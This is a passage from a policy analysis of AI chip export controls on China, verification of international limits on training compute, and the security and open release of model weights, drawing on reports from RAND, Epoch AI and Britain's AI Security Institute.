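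A day earlier, the Commerce Department had closed a large gap in its controls. Chinese companies could not import the best chips, but they could rent them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Exporters also need a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American. The same rule scrapped an unenforced plan from January 2025 that had sorted most countries into tiers.

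Congress wants to go further. By early December its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, but none of the three was law yet. Eastland describes their final form in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking tools and then impose controls on foreign companies directly. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of exported chips or monitor the inventory.

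In March 2026, the chip industry's association called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track its chips. Nvidia has since said it will require some cloud companies abroad to use its own tracking software.

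One method of locating a chip relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip from a computer in Singapore takes 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 900 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. The method works only if the reply comes from the chip itself, and it does not reveal who is using the chip or for what.

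### What kept chips out of China

A shortage of chips in China has three possible causes: Chinese firms cannot make them, foreign governments block their sale, or Beijing discourages companies from buying them. The cause differs from one product to the next.

| Input | Can Chinese firms make enough? | Do foreign governments allow sales? | Does Beijing allow purchases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | No | No | No known limit |
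| HBM | No | No | No known limit |
| Blackwell and newer chips | No equal | No | Untested |
| H200 | No equal | Yes, with conditions, from January 2026 | In small numbers |

The H200 is the most useful case because the American restriction eased while the chip stayed the same. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong in November, awaiting Beijing's permission, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure comes from two anonymous people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. An eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 in China a year earlier, and at that price per chip the stock would be worth more than $22 billion, nine times Nvidia's sales to China that quarter. Perhaps most of the chips still belonged to Nvidia or to middlemen, or the figure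 is too high. Even so, Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, also says China had largely refused deliveries before Nvidia stopped them (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)).

Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for the same eight-chip server, three times the price a year earlier. The increase is a rare direct measurement of how far restrictions can raise the cost model's M for a buyer who has to use the unofficial market. Rising memory prices probably account for part of it, but Beijing was at least as responsible as Washington for the rest.

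Beijing was prepared to let companies buy some Nvidia H200s for training, which Chinese chips do worst, but wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference. Chinese laboratories already divide the work in roughly this way. DeepSeek, for example, plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei chips while still training on Nvidia's. Each order also gives Huawei experience it needs to improve. Beijing is therefore accepting a disadvantage now to escape the American bottleneck later, rather than exercising restraint.

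China still lacks Blackwell and newer chips because the United States refuses to sell them, and American export restrictions also caused the first three years of China's shortage. Washington's export licences and Beijing's import permits matter as much as they do only because SMIC and CXMT cannot match TSMC and SK Hynix in manufacturing.

### Smuggled and rented chips

In a 2025 report for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle figure. They worked from press reports and other public evidence, which explains the wide range.

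Comparing smuggling with China's other sources of chips requires adjusting for differences in chip performance. Analysts expected Nvidia to sell about a million H20s in China in 2024, but an H20 does only about 15% as many operations per second as an H100, so a million would equal about 150,000 H100s. By the same measure, the 200,000 chips that Huawei would make in 2025, the most that Kessler expected, equal about 160,000 H100s. If most of the smuggled chips were of the H100's class, then smuggling, legal imports and domestic production each supplied a roughly similar amount of raw computing power, although at the low end of the CNAS range smuggling added very little. The comparison mixes two years and ignores memory, where the H20 is stronger than the H100.

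Individual cases suggest that the low end is too low for later years. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarizes an NBC report. If the charge is true, this scheme alone moved goods worth slightly more than Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October.

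Chinese firms may have obtained more computing by renting chips abroad than by any of these means. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year. By comparison, licensed sales at the October quarter's pace would bring in less than $10 billion a year. The forecast covers the new licences for five countries as well as rented computing, and Nvidia says other customers would buy any chips freed up. Still, it suggests that for years the controls mostly restricted where chips were located, while Chinese firms got much of their computing from chips outside China.

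### Excludable, but not like uranium

Advocates of chip controls can argue that no earlier general-purpose technology had an input so easy to withhold. Anyone with coal and iron could build a steam engine, and electricity needed only copper, magnets and something to turn them. An advanced AI chip needs a machine from one Dutch company, processing mostly available from one Taiwanese company, and memory from three suppliers. China has spent heavily to replace all of these suppliers since at least 2015, when it launched its Made in China 2025 plan. After four years of controls, its leading laboratories still prefer Nvidia chips for training.

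Critics answer that AI has nothing equivalent to enriched uranium. A state cannot build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, and no supplier could legally sell it a weaker substitute in unlimited quantities. A laboratory without the best chips can use a larger number of weaker ones, wait longer, rent better chips abroad or find a method that needs less computing. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

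DeepSeek is the critics' best example. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, competed with leading American models of the time. The company reported training it on 2,048 H800 chips for about 2.8 million chip-hours, at a cost of $5.6 million. That sum covers the final run but excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. The H800 was legal to sell in China until October 2023, and it was as fast as the banned H100 except when exchanging data with other chips. V3 therefore shows how much a skilled team could do with chips that the first rule allowed, but it is much weaker evidence of what the team could have done without them.

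It also does not show that computing power had stopped mattering. A few months earlier, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than a lack of money. Chinese firms later rented Nvidia chips abroad and paid triple the usual price for smuggled ones, which they probably would not have done if clever methods had been enough. Nobody knows how good their models would have been without the controls.

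In November 2026 the United States set a limit of 750 chips for rented data centres. Based on the DeepSeek figures, a company could repeat V3's training within that limit in about five months. The rule may still keep Chinese firms from renting enough computing power for the newest models, which use far more.

The critics are right that chips are not necessary for AI in the way that fissile material is for nuclear weapons. But the advocates' claim is about denying access, and there they have the better case, at least for chipmaking machines. Finished chips are much harder to withhold because they are small and valuable, factories make millions of them, and people on other continents can use them remotely.

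### CoCom

The United States has restricted technology exports to a rival before. From 1949 to 1994, it ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) with Japan and most of its NATO allies. CoCom kept lists of technology that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) uses this history to argue that controls against China will weaken over time.

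It is hard to say whether CoCom's export controls worked. The Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades despite them. An American official who had run the controls estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to a lead of two to five years over the Soviets in electronics, but a later CIA study found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers, and investigators traced these to milling machines that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold in breach of the rules.

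Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not absorb and spread the technology it obtained. Libya had the same kind of trouble with Khan's centrifuges. China's companies are far more capable, so leaked goods should help China more than similar leaks helped the Soviet Union. China is also a major customer of the countries whose help Washington needs, and most of them feel less threatened by China than they did by the Soviet Union.

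CoCom's lists also kept growing. Officials began with military goods, then added civilian computers and machine tools that an army could also use. By the 1970s the Pentagon wanted to control the know-how behind them. Longer lists blocked more of allied companies' sales and gave them more reason to cheat. American chip controls have expanded in the same way, from a few firms to a whole industry, and then to data centres in Malaysia and Brazil.

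The comparison is less convincing for AI chips because they cannot make other chips and are outdated within a few years, so smugglers have to keep bringing in new ones. A smuggled milling machine can shape propellers for decades. CoCom also had to watch many producers of ordinary machine tools, whereas only one company makes EUV machines today. The comparison applies better to DUV lithography, where SMIC still relies on machines that ASML sold it legally. ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue in 2026. The Match Act originally banned the company from servicing restricted machines there, but Congress softened it to require American permission instead.

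### Which suppliers have to agree

Controls on making chips are less vulnerable to a single supplier giving in than controls on buying them. China needs lithography, memory and many other inputs to make advanced AI chips at home, so a firm refusal by one supplier can hold it back even if another gives in. But it needs only one willing source to buy or rent finished chips.

Suppose three governments each have an 80% chance of refusing to supply chip technology throughout the next decade, and each decides independently. If each controls a different indispensable part of chipmaking, one refusal is enough to block production, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. If each could instead sell or rent out finished chips, all three have to refuse, and the probability of that is 0.8³, or about 51%. Real governments' decisions are not independent, because the United States can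 threaten foreign companies that use American technology, and a common crisis could make all the governments give in at once.

The first figure also holds only if China cannot replace the parts itself. If CXMT closes its gap in three to five years, South Korea's refusal to sell memory will matter much less, and more will depend on the Dutch and on how soon China has a working EUV machine. For now, a change of policy in Seoul would help Huawei faster than one in The Hague, because Huawei could put Korean memory into chips within months, while SMIC would need years to learn to use an EUV machine.

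The Netherlands has refused to let EUV machines go to China since 2019, under several governments. The United States has been less consistent about finished chips. It restricted the H20 in April 2025, released it that summer, then approved the stronger H200, and is now close to passing laws restricting exports of still stronger chips. Existing law lets the Commerce Department loosen most of these rules without asking Congress (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). Officials were divided even over the November rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote for a Commerce Department criticized for weak enforcement. Asked about a related dispute over whether to blacklist a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, Trump said that one side wanted to be friendly with China, the other wanted "a blowup", and both views were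 acceptable (The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*).

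## Limits on training compute by agreement

An agreement to limit training compute would let both sides keep their chips but restrict how they use them, whereas export controls are meant to keep chips away from a rival. Each side would declare its largest training runs in advance, or keep them below an agreed number of operations, and let the other side check. Such an agreement would not depend on Dutch or Korean suppliers, so it could still work after China learned to make its own advanced chips. But unlike an export control, it would need the rival's consent and evidence from inside the rival's data centres.

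### Caps, licences and warnings

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning any AI system above an agreed amount of compute, with an international agency to enforce the ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much more detailed draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want to postpone AI that is much smarter than people, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. People could still use existing models, but nobody could train a new one with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴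 FLOP.

An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at most, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this speed, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10²². The exemption for small sites therefore barely weakens the ban but makes the approval rule for medium-sized runs easy to ignore.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for limiting training compute. Four of them name a figure for an outright ban, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A 100-day training run would need about 290 H100s to reach the lowest limit and about 290,000 to reach the highest. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. But a low limit is harder to verify, because a run that breaks it can use so few chips.

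Training compute is only a proxy for how dangerous a model is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a developer's case that its model is safe. It uses compute thresholds instead because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write such a rule.

A milder agreement would not cap the size of training runs. In the test case that Daley examines, the United States and China must declare any run above a set size and let the other side monitor it. This would make each less likely to be surprised by the other. Daley thinks the agreement could appeal to both governments only if neither expects a short lead in AI to become permanent. A government that did expect that would have little reason to warn its rival.

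### Counting chip time

Counting chips cannot reveal an undeclared training run, so inspectors would have to measure how much the chips are used. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which power meters and other sensors estimate how much work a data centre has done. The operator's declared uses then have to add up to that total, much as the uranium leaving an enrichment plant has to match what went in.

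Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator declares 4.5 million hours of inference, 2 million of approved training and 0.5 million of idle time. The unexplained 0.2 million hours are less than 3% of the total, but they are enough for about 3 × 10²³ operations. Four such months would add up to more than the 10²⁴ limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so the sensors would have to be very accurate.

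An operator could also describe forbidden training as inference. To test a declaration, inspectors could take the states a developer saved at intervals during a run, repeat the work between one state and the next on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results. They would not have to repeat the whole run. If the operator had faked 5% of the intervals, checking 60 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. In practice, the same computation can give slightly different results each time, and a cheat might prepare code and data designed to pass the test. Inspectors would also be handling a company's most valuable secrets.

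| What inspectors need to know | Possible evidence | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | Production and sales records | Partly ready: owners known for about three quarters |
| Whether large sites are hidden | Satellite images, electricity records | Good for large sites, poor for small ones |
| How hard the chips worked | Power meters and other sensors | Needs development and testing |
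| What they computed | Tamper-evident logs on the chip, devices that copy network traffic, repeated runs | Unsolved technical and security problems |
| Whether staff know of violations | Whistleblowers, interviews, spying | Available now, with uncertain results |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification from such methods. They found a plausible way past every obstacle they identified, but these solutions still need testing. They expect cheats to get around the chip-based methods and the external sensors until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

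None of this helps if the chips are in a building that inspectors don't know about. Large data centres need distinctive cooling equipment that satellites can see. In the one test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records offer limited help because cryptocurrency miners and factories also draw a steady load around the clock.

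Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. They say nobody could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if an owner hid its chips. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, since the estimates use only public research.

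### What nuclear inspectors missed

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how inspectors and sensors performed under nonproliferation treaties, American–Russian arms limits and nuclear test bans. For each type of agreement, the strongest system in wide use has had no known major failure, but weaker early systems failed. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities while the IAEA was inspecting only the ones they declared.

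That gap came from how negotiators designed the system. Many of them thought that intelligence agencies would find secret plants, that most states could not build a complete set of nuclear facilities alone, and that governments would never accept more intrusive inspections. Current proposals for AI have a similar weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten find that these proposals include many measures for monitoring declared data centres but focus less on finding hidden ones.

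The good record of the strongest systems is also less reassuring than it seems. The IAEA's Additional Protocol is nearly untested, because as far as anyone knows no state has built a secret plant for making fissile material while the protocol was in force there. Baker also acknowledges that a violation that stayed secret would not appear in the record. Since Baker wrote, Iran has shown that a state can shut inspectors out.

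Baker is still cautiously optimistic, and argues that with enough preparation, checking AI chips would be about as hard as problems that nuclear inspectors have already handled. Engineers would need secure, affordable ways to check a chip without exposing its owner's secrets. Inspectors did something similar under New START, when they counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. Governments would also need to begin with limited inspections that they could expand quickly when political conditions allowed. The IAEA, for example, started with research reactors, and the superpowers opened their intermediate-range missiles to inspection before their long-range ones.

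Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are more doubtful. They point out that nuclear inspectors can measure something physical, such as the neutrons coming from a missile's warheads, against an objective standard, but that nothing comparable reveals in advance whether an AI system will do harm. This is a good objection to inspecting models for danger but a weaker one to limiting compute, since chips, electricity and time are all measurable. However, the IAEA has been able to use the same rule of thumb for decades because how much uranium a bomb needs depends mostly on physics. An agreement on compute would have no such constant, because the relation between compute and danger keeps changing.

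### How a threshold ages

Suppose an agreement bans runs above 10²⁶ FLOP because the parties believe that a model of that size would be dangerous. Running at 40% of its top speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one H100 does

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.46 × 10²¹ operations

so the run needs 10²⁶ ÷ (3.46 × 10²¹), or about 29,000 chips. Those chips would draw around 29 megawatts, and satellites would probably reveal the site.

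Researchers then find ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the number of chips needed after t years is

29,000 ÷ rᵗ

If the compute requirement falls 3-fold each year, it falls 27-fold in three years, and about 1,100 chips are enough. If it falls 6-fold each year, it falls 216-fold over the same period, and about 135 chips are enough. The threshold is still 10²⁶, but a developer can now reach the same capability with far less compute, at a site that satellites could not tell from an ordinary commercial building.

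The published rates are very uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

C = k × log F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k). The average values of Δb (0.297) and k (0.168) give a factor of about 6. But k could be estimated from only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama. One family implies a factor of 4 and another a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50.

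*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a rate of about 3.5 times a year, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. It also relies on very few model families, and one of them is again a version of Llama, so the two results are not fully independent. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates as high as 60 times a year.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions what these rates measure. It cites an earlier estimate of about 2.8 times a year but argues that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Developers adopted the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and balanced model size and training data better. Both changes save more compute in larger training runs. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from the growth of training runs, and developers with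 few chips may benefit less than the average rate suggests. If so, 1,100 chips would be too few after three years, and the threshold would become outdated more slowly.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after three years | Time until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, lowest | None | 29,000 | Never |
| Earlier estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.8 times | 1,300 | 12 months |
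| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 times | 675 | 10 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6 times | 135 | 7 months |
| Ho and colleagues, highest | 50 times | Fewer than one | 3 months |

The highest rate can't last for three years, because by then such a model would have to be trained on less than one chip. The middle rows are more useful. In each of them, the training run shrinks within roughly a year to about the size at which satellites can no longer reliably detect it.

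The parties could lower the threshold to keep up. After three years it would have to be about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the slower rate of 3 times a year, or about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP at 6 times. Each cut would have to come quickly and would bring more developers and smaller sites under inspection. Baker found that nuclear inspectors got new powers much sooner when a majority vote was enough than when every state's legislature had to ratify the change, so letting a technical body set the threshold would help.

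Scher and colleagues also propose restricting research that makes training more efficient. Barnett, who helped write their draft, thinks restraint would not last more than a few months without some such restriction. Restricting research would be harder to verify than limiting chips. Inspectors could interview the fairly small number of leading researchers, but governments are unlikely to open secret military programmes, and interviews would achieve little once AI systems could do the research themselves.

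### Leaders under a cap

Defenders of compute limits can reply that the largest training runs keep growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a 2024 estimate that the compute behind notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. After three years at that rate, a developer that started at 10²⁶ FLOP would want about 69 times as much. A fixed cap would then severely constrain the leading developers, even though many others could match the models of three years earlier.

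The cap would slow the leading developers but not stop them. Ho and colleagues estimate that the most capable models improve by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, better algorithms would still add about 0.3 units a year. A cap might therefore cut the pace of progress by nearly half, though their range for the second figure is 0.1 to 0.5, so the cut could be much larger or very small. If improving algorithms depends on ever larger training runs, a cap would slow that improvement too.

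Verification also looks easier if the aim is to stop any developer from gaining a clear lead. A developer might need only a thousand chips to secretly reproduce an old capability, but to gain a clear lead it would have to use much more compute than its rivals. A run at ten times the cap would take about 290,000 H100s for 100 days, however efficient everyone's algorithms had become. A run that large would be very hard to hide, and it is the kind of violation that would most worry a rival government.

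Whether the reply succeeds depends on what the parties fear. If each fears that the other will pull far ahead, a cap on the largest runs can keep working while older capabilities spread. If they fear one particular capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, the cap only gives them a few years to prepare. A cap also lets followers catch up with leaders, who can no longer scale up their largest runs, so the leaders have a reason to refuse it.

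### Longer inference and scattered training

A cap on training compute does not cover the compute a model uses afterwards. Reasoning models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and they often do better when they take longer. Ho and colleagues found that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and that frontier progress became almost twice as fast from about April 2024. The speedup began some months before the first reasoning models came out, so something else must have contributed.

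Developers also give these models extra training in how to reason, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from longer inference alone. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers this training with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model. Scher and colleagues do not consider today's models catastrophically dangerous, so their draft would not restrict inference on existing models.

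An agreement that limits training compute would have to change if longer inference made a permitted model dangerous. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on just a few, so inspectors would have to monitor far smaller sites. The problem is less serious if a model becomes dangerous only with an enormous amount of inference, because that would need a large cluster, which the agreement would already cover.

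Training can also be spread over several sites. Chips in a training run normally exchange results constantly, so developers put them close together with very fast connections. Newer methods need much less communication, and Barnett reports that leading AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on them. He cites this research as a warning, but cites no case of a government or company using it to hide a leading model. Possible responses include limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, and watching internet traffic for signs of a shared run. Scattering the chips also has disadvantages for a cheater, since each additional site requires more purchases and staff and creates more chances for someone to talk.

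For now, this leak matters mainly because it weakens any rule that exempts small sites. Together with better algorithms, it could eventually force an agreement written for a few dozen giant data centres to cover thousands of ordinary ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100s.

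### Better monitoring can mean better spying

Daley argues that better sensors, which would seem to make an agreement easier, can also make it harder, because the analysis that detects a forbidden training run can reveal much else. A series of reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's data centres are, and how quickly it could mobilise them in a crisis. Even a brief report could be revealing when combined with satellite images, job advertisements and purchase records. The other side can also store the data and analyse it again years later with better AI.

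Daley describes a loop in which a government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, leaving more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. More capable AI speeds up this loop because it improves both detection and espionage.

The argument extends Coe and Vaynman's account of why arms control is rare, but Daley offers no case in which better monitoring prevented an agreement. The 1987 missile treaty suggests that better monitoring can help, since a sensor that revealed only whether a missile was banned helped make inspections acceptable. Logs from a data centre could reveal much more than that sensor did, so Daley's warning applies most to systems that collect detailed records and rely on inspectors to ignore what they don't need.

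His first remedy, which he calls filterability, is to design the system to report compliance and as little else as possible. The inspected country should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown that they can measure and reduce leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says it is still conjecture that this would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. He also wants experts to test possible ways of cheating under rules agreed in advance, with results that other teams can repeat. This would make it harder for opponents to treat every imaginable trick as proof that the agreement cannot work.

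Daley also recommends joint technical tests before governments settle their negotiating positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too fast for so long a process, so he suggests short rounds of testing by laboratories, chipmakers and government agencies, which could begin unofficially.

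A violation would also leave little time to respond. The 29,000-chip training run described above finishes in 100 days. If inspectors took 30 days to notice it and another 20 to confirm what it was, diplomats would have 50 days left, far less than the 18 months in the earlier plutonium example. Once training ended, the developer could copy the model. Daley therefore wants checks during training and penalties agreed in advance, such as extra inspections or a loss of access to each other's markets.

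### Between missile silos and biotechnology

Daley places the computing clusters behind leading models between missile silos, which are easy to see and have one purpose, and biotechnology, where the same vessel can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Vaynman and Volpe score high-performance computers less favourably, putting them in the dead zone. Their scores are right for a rule against military AI, because a cluster looks the same whether it is training a chatbot or a targeting system, and the same chips may serve companies, spies and armed forces.

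A limit on the size of training runs is easier to verify than a limit on military use, because inspectors only have to determine whether a run is too large. If an agreement banned very large clusters altogether, outsiders could identify them without inspections, as they can warships and aircraft. But the economic cost would be enormous, since the same clusters run the models that businesses already use.

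An agreement that allows large clusters and restricts only training is therefore more realistic but harder to verify, because training and inference look much alike from outside the building. Under such an agreement, compute is moderately distinguishable at best, and its integration is high and rising. It stays out of the dead zone only if inspectors can use sensors and logs to learn what the chips are doing without learning much else, and only while the runs that matter are large enough to find. As algorithms improve and forbidden runs need fewer chips, compute becomes more like biotechnology.

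## Model weights: control of something that can be copied

A compute limit restrains a developer only until training ends. After that the developer has a file of weights, and anyone who wants to keep the model from spreading has to prevent copying. If a model has one trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. An internet link that carries one gigabit (10⁹ bits) a second moves it in

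8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

and the original stays where it was.

Unlike a bomb maker, an AI developer pays the main cost only once. RAND's study of how to protect weights (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who obtains finished weights avoids such costs and needs only the model's architecture and the compute to run it. The weights themselves might reveal the architecture, which is the layout of the model's calculations. RAND put the cost of the compute at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

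If a model cost $78 million to train and runs on a $300,000 server, an outsider's material cost M falls by a factor of 260 when the developer publishes the weights.

### A design, a material or a weapon

Weights are information, like a bomb design, but they contain the results of training, so whoever copies them doesn't have to repeat that work. Pakistan still had most of the work to do after it obtained a Chinese bomb blueprint and Khan's centrifuge drawings.

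An algorithmic insight, a technique that improves models or makes them cheaper to train, is a closer counterpart to a bomb design than model weights are. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds that insights are much harder to contain than weights, because they exist in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a casual conversation. But a rival who learns one must still pay for a training run.

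Weights resemble fissile material in that few organisations can produce the best ones, and only with large industrial facilities. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects this comparison, arguing that nuclear export controls work because suppliers control something nobody can get without them, whereas people can copy software indefinitely. This argument holds for published models but is too broad, because developers do keep unpublished ones from everyone else. The comparison fails more clearly on accounting, because copying weights leaves the originals in place and an inventory check would not reveal the theft.

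Weights are closest to a finished weapon in how quickly they become useful, since they work as soon as someone loads them. But a warhead has one purpose, while most uses of a capable model are harmless. Causing physical harm with a model usually also requires something else, such as a laboratory. AI Frontiers adds that even a crude, old bomb transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually. A year-old model may therefore be worth little in a contest between great powers, but it could still be used against a hospital whose defences are just as old.

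None of the three comparisons captures copying, for which a pathogen culture is a closer match.

### Open release

Most weights spread because their developers publish them. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, have released many of the strongest open-weight models. Meta returned to open release in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion weights, according to NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*.

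In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. On its index, which combines scores from many tests, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points, so the overall gap does not seem to be closing.

Britain's AI Security Institute measured the lag on cyberattack skills alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It used two kinds of test. The first gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. The second required models to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One such attack had 32 steps and would take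 a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results may overstate what either model could do to a well-protected company.

| Measurement | Skills tested | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
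| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |

In October 2026, a separate index put the lag in cyber capabilities of Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The two groups used different tests, so the figures don't show whether the gap has widened since July.

A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. AISI found that two closed models made some of their biggest jumps in cyber skill in April 2026, but it does not claim that open models will repeat them on schedule. The Decoder reports that a joint British and American test later found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on cyberattack tasks.

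AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems. Even if closed developers kept their weights secret, their capabilities would remain exclusive for only some months, as long as other developers kept catching up and publishing their own models.

### Theft and RAND's five levels

Thieves and leakers can spread weights that a developer meant to keep private. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights soon appeared online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked.

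RAND's 2024 report drew on interviews with 32 experts and proposed five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

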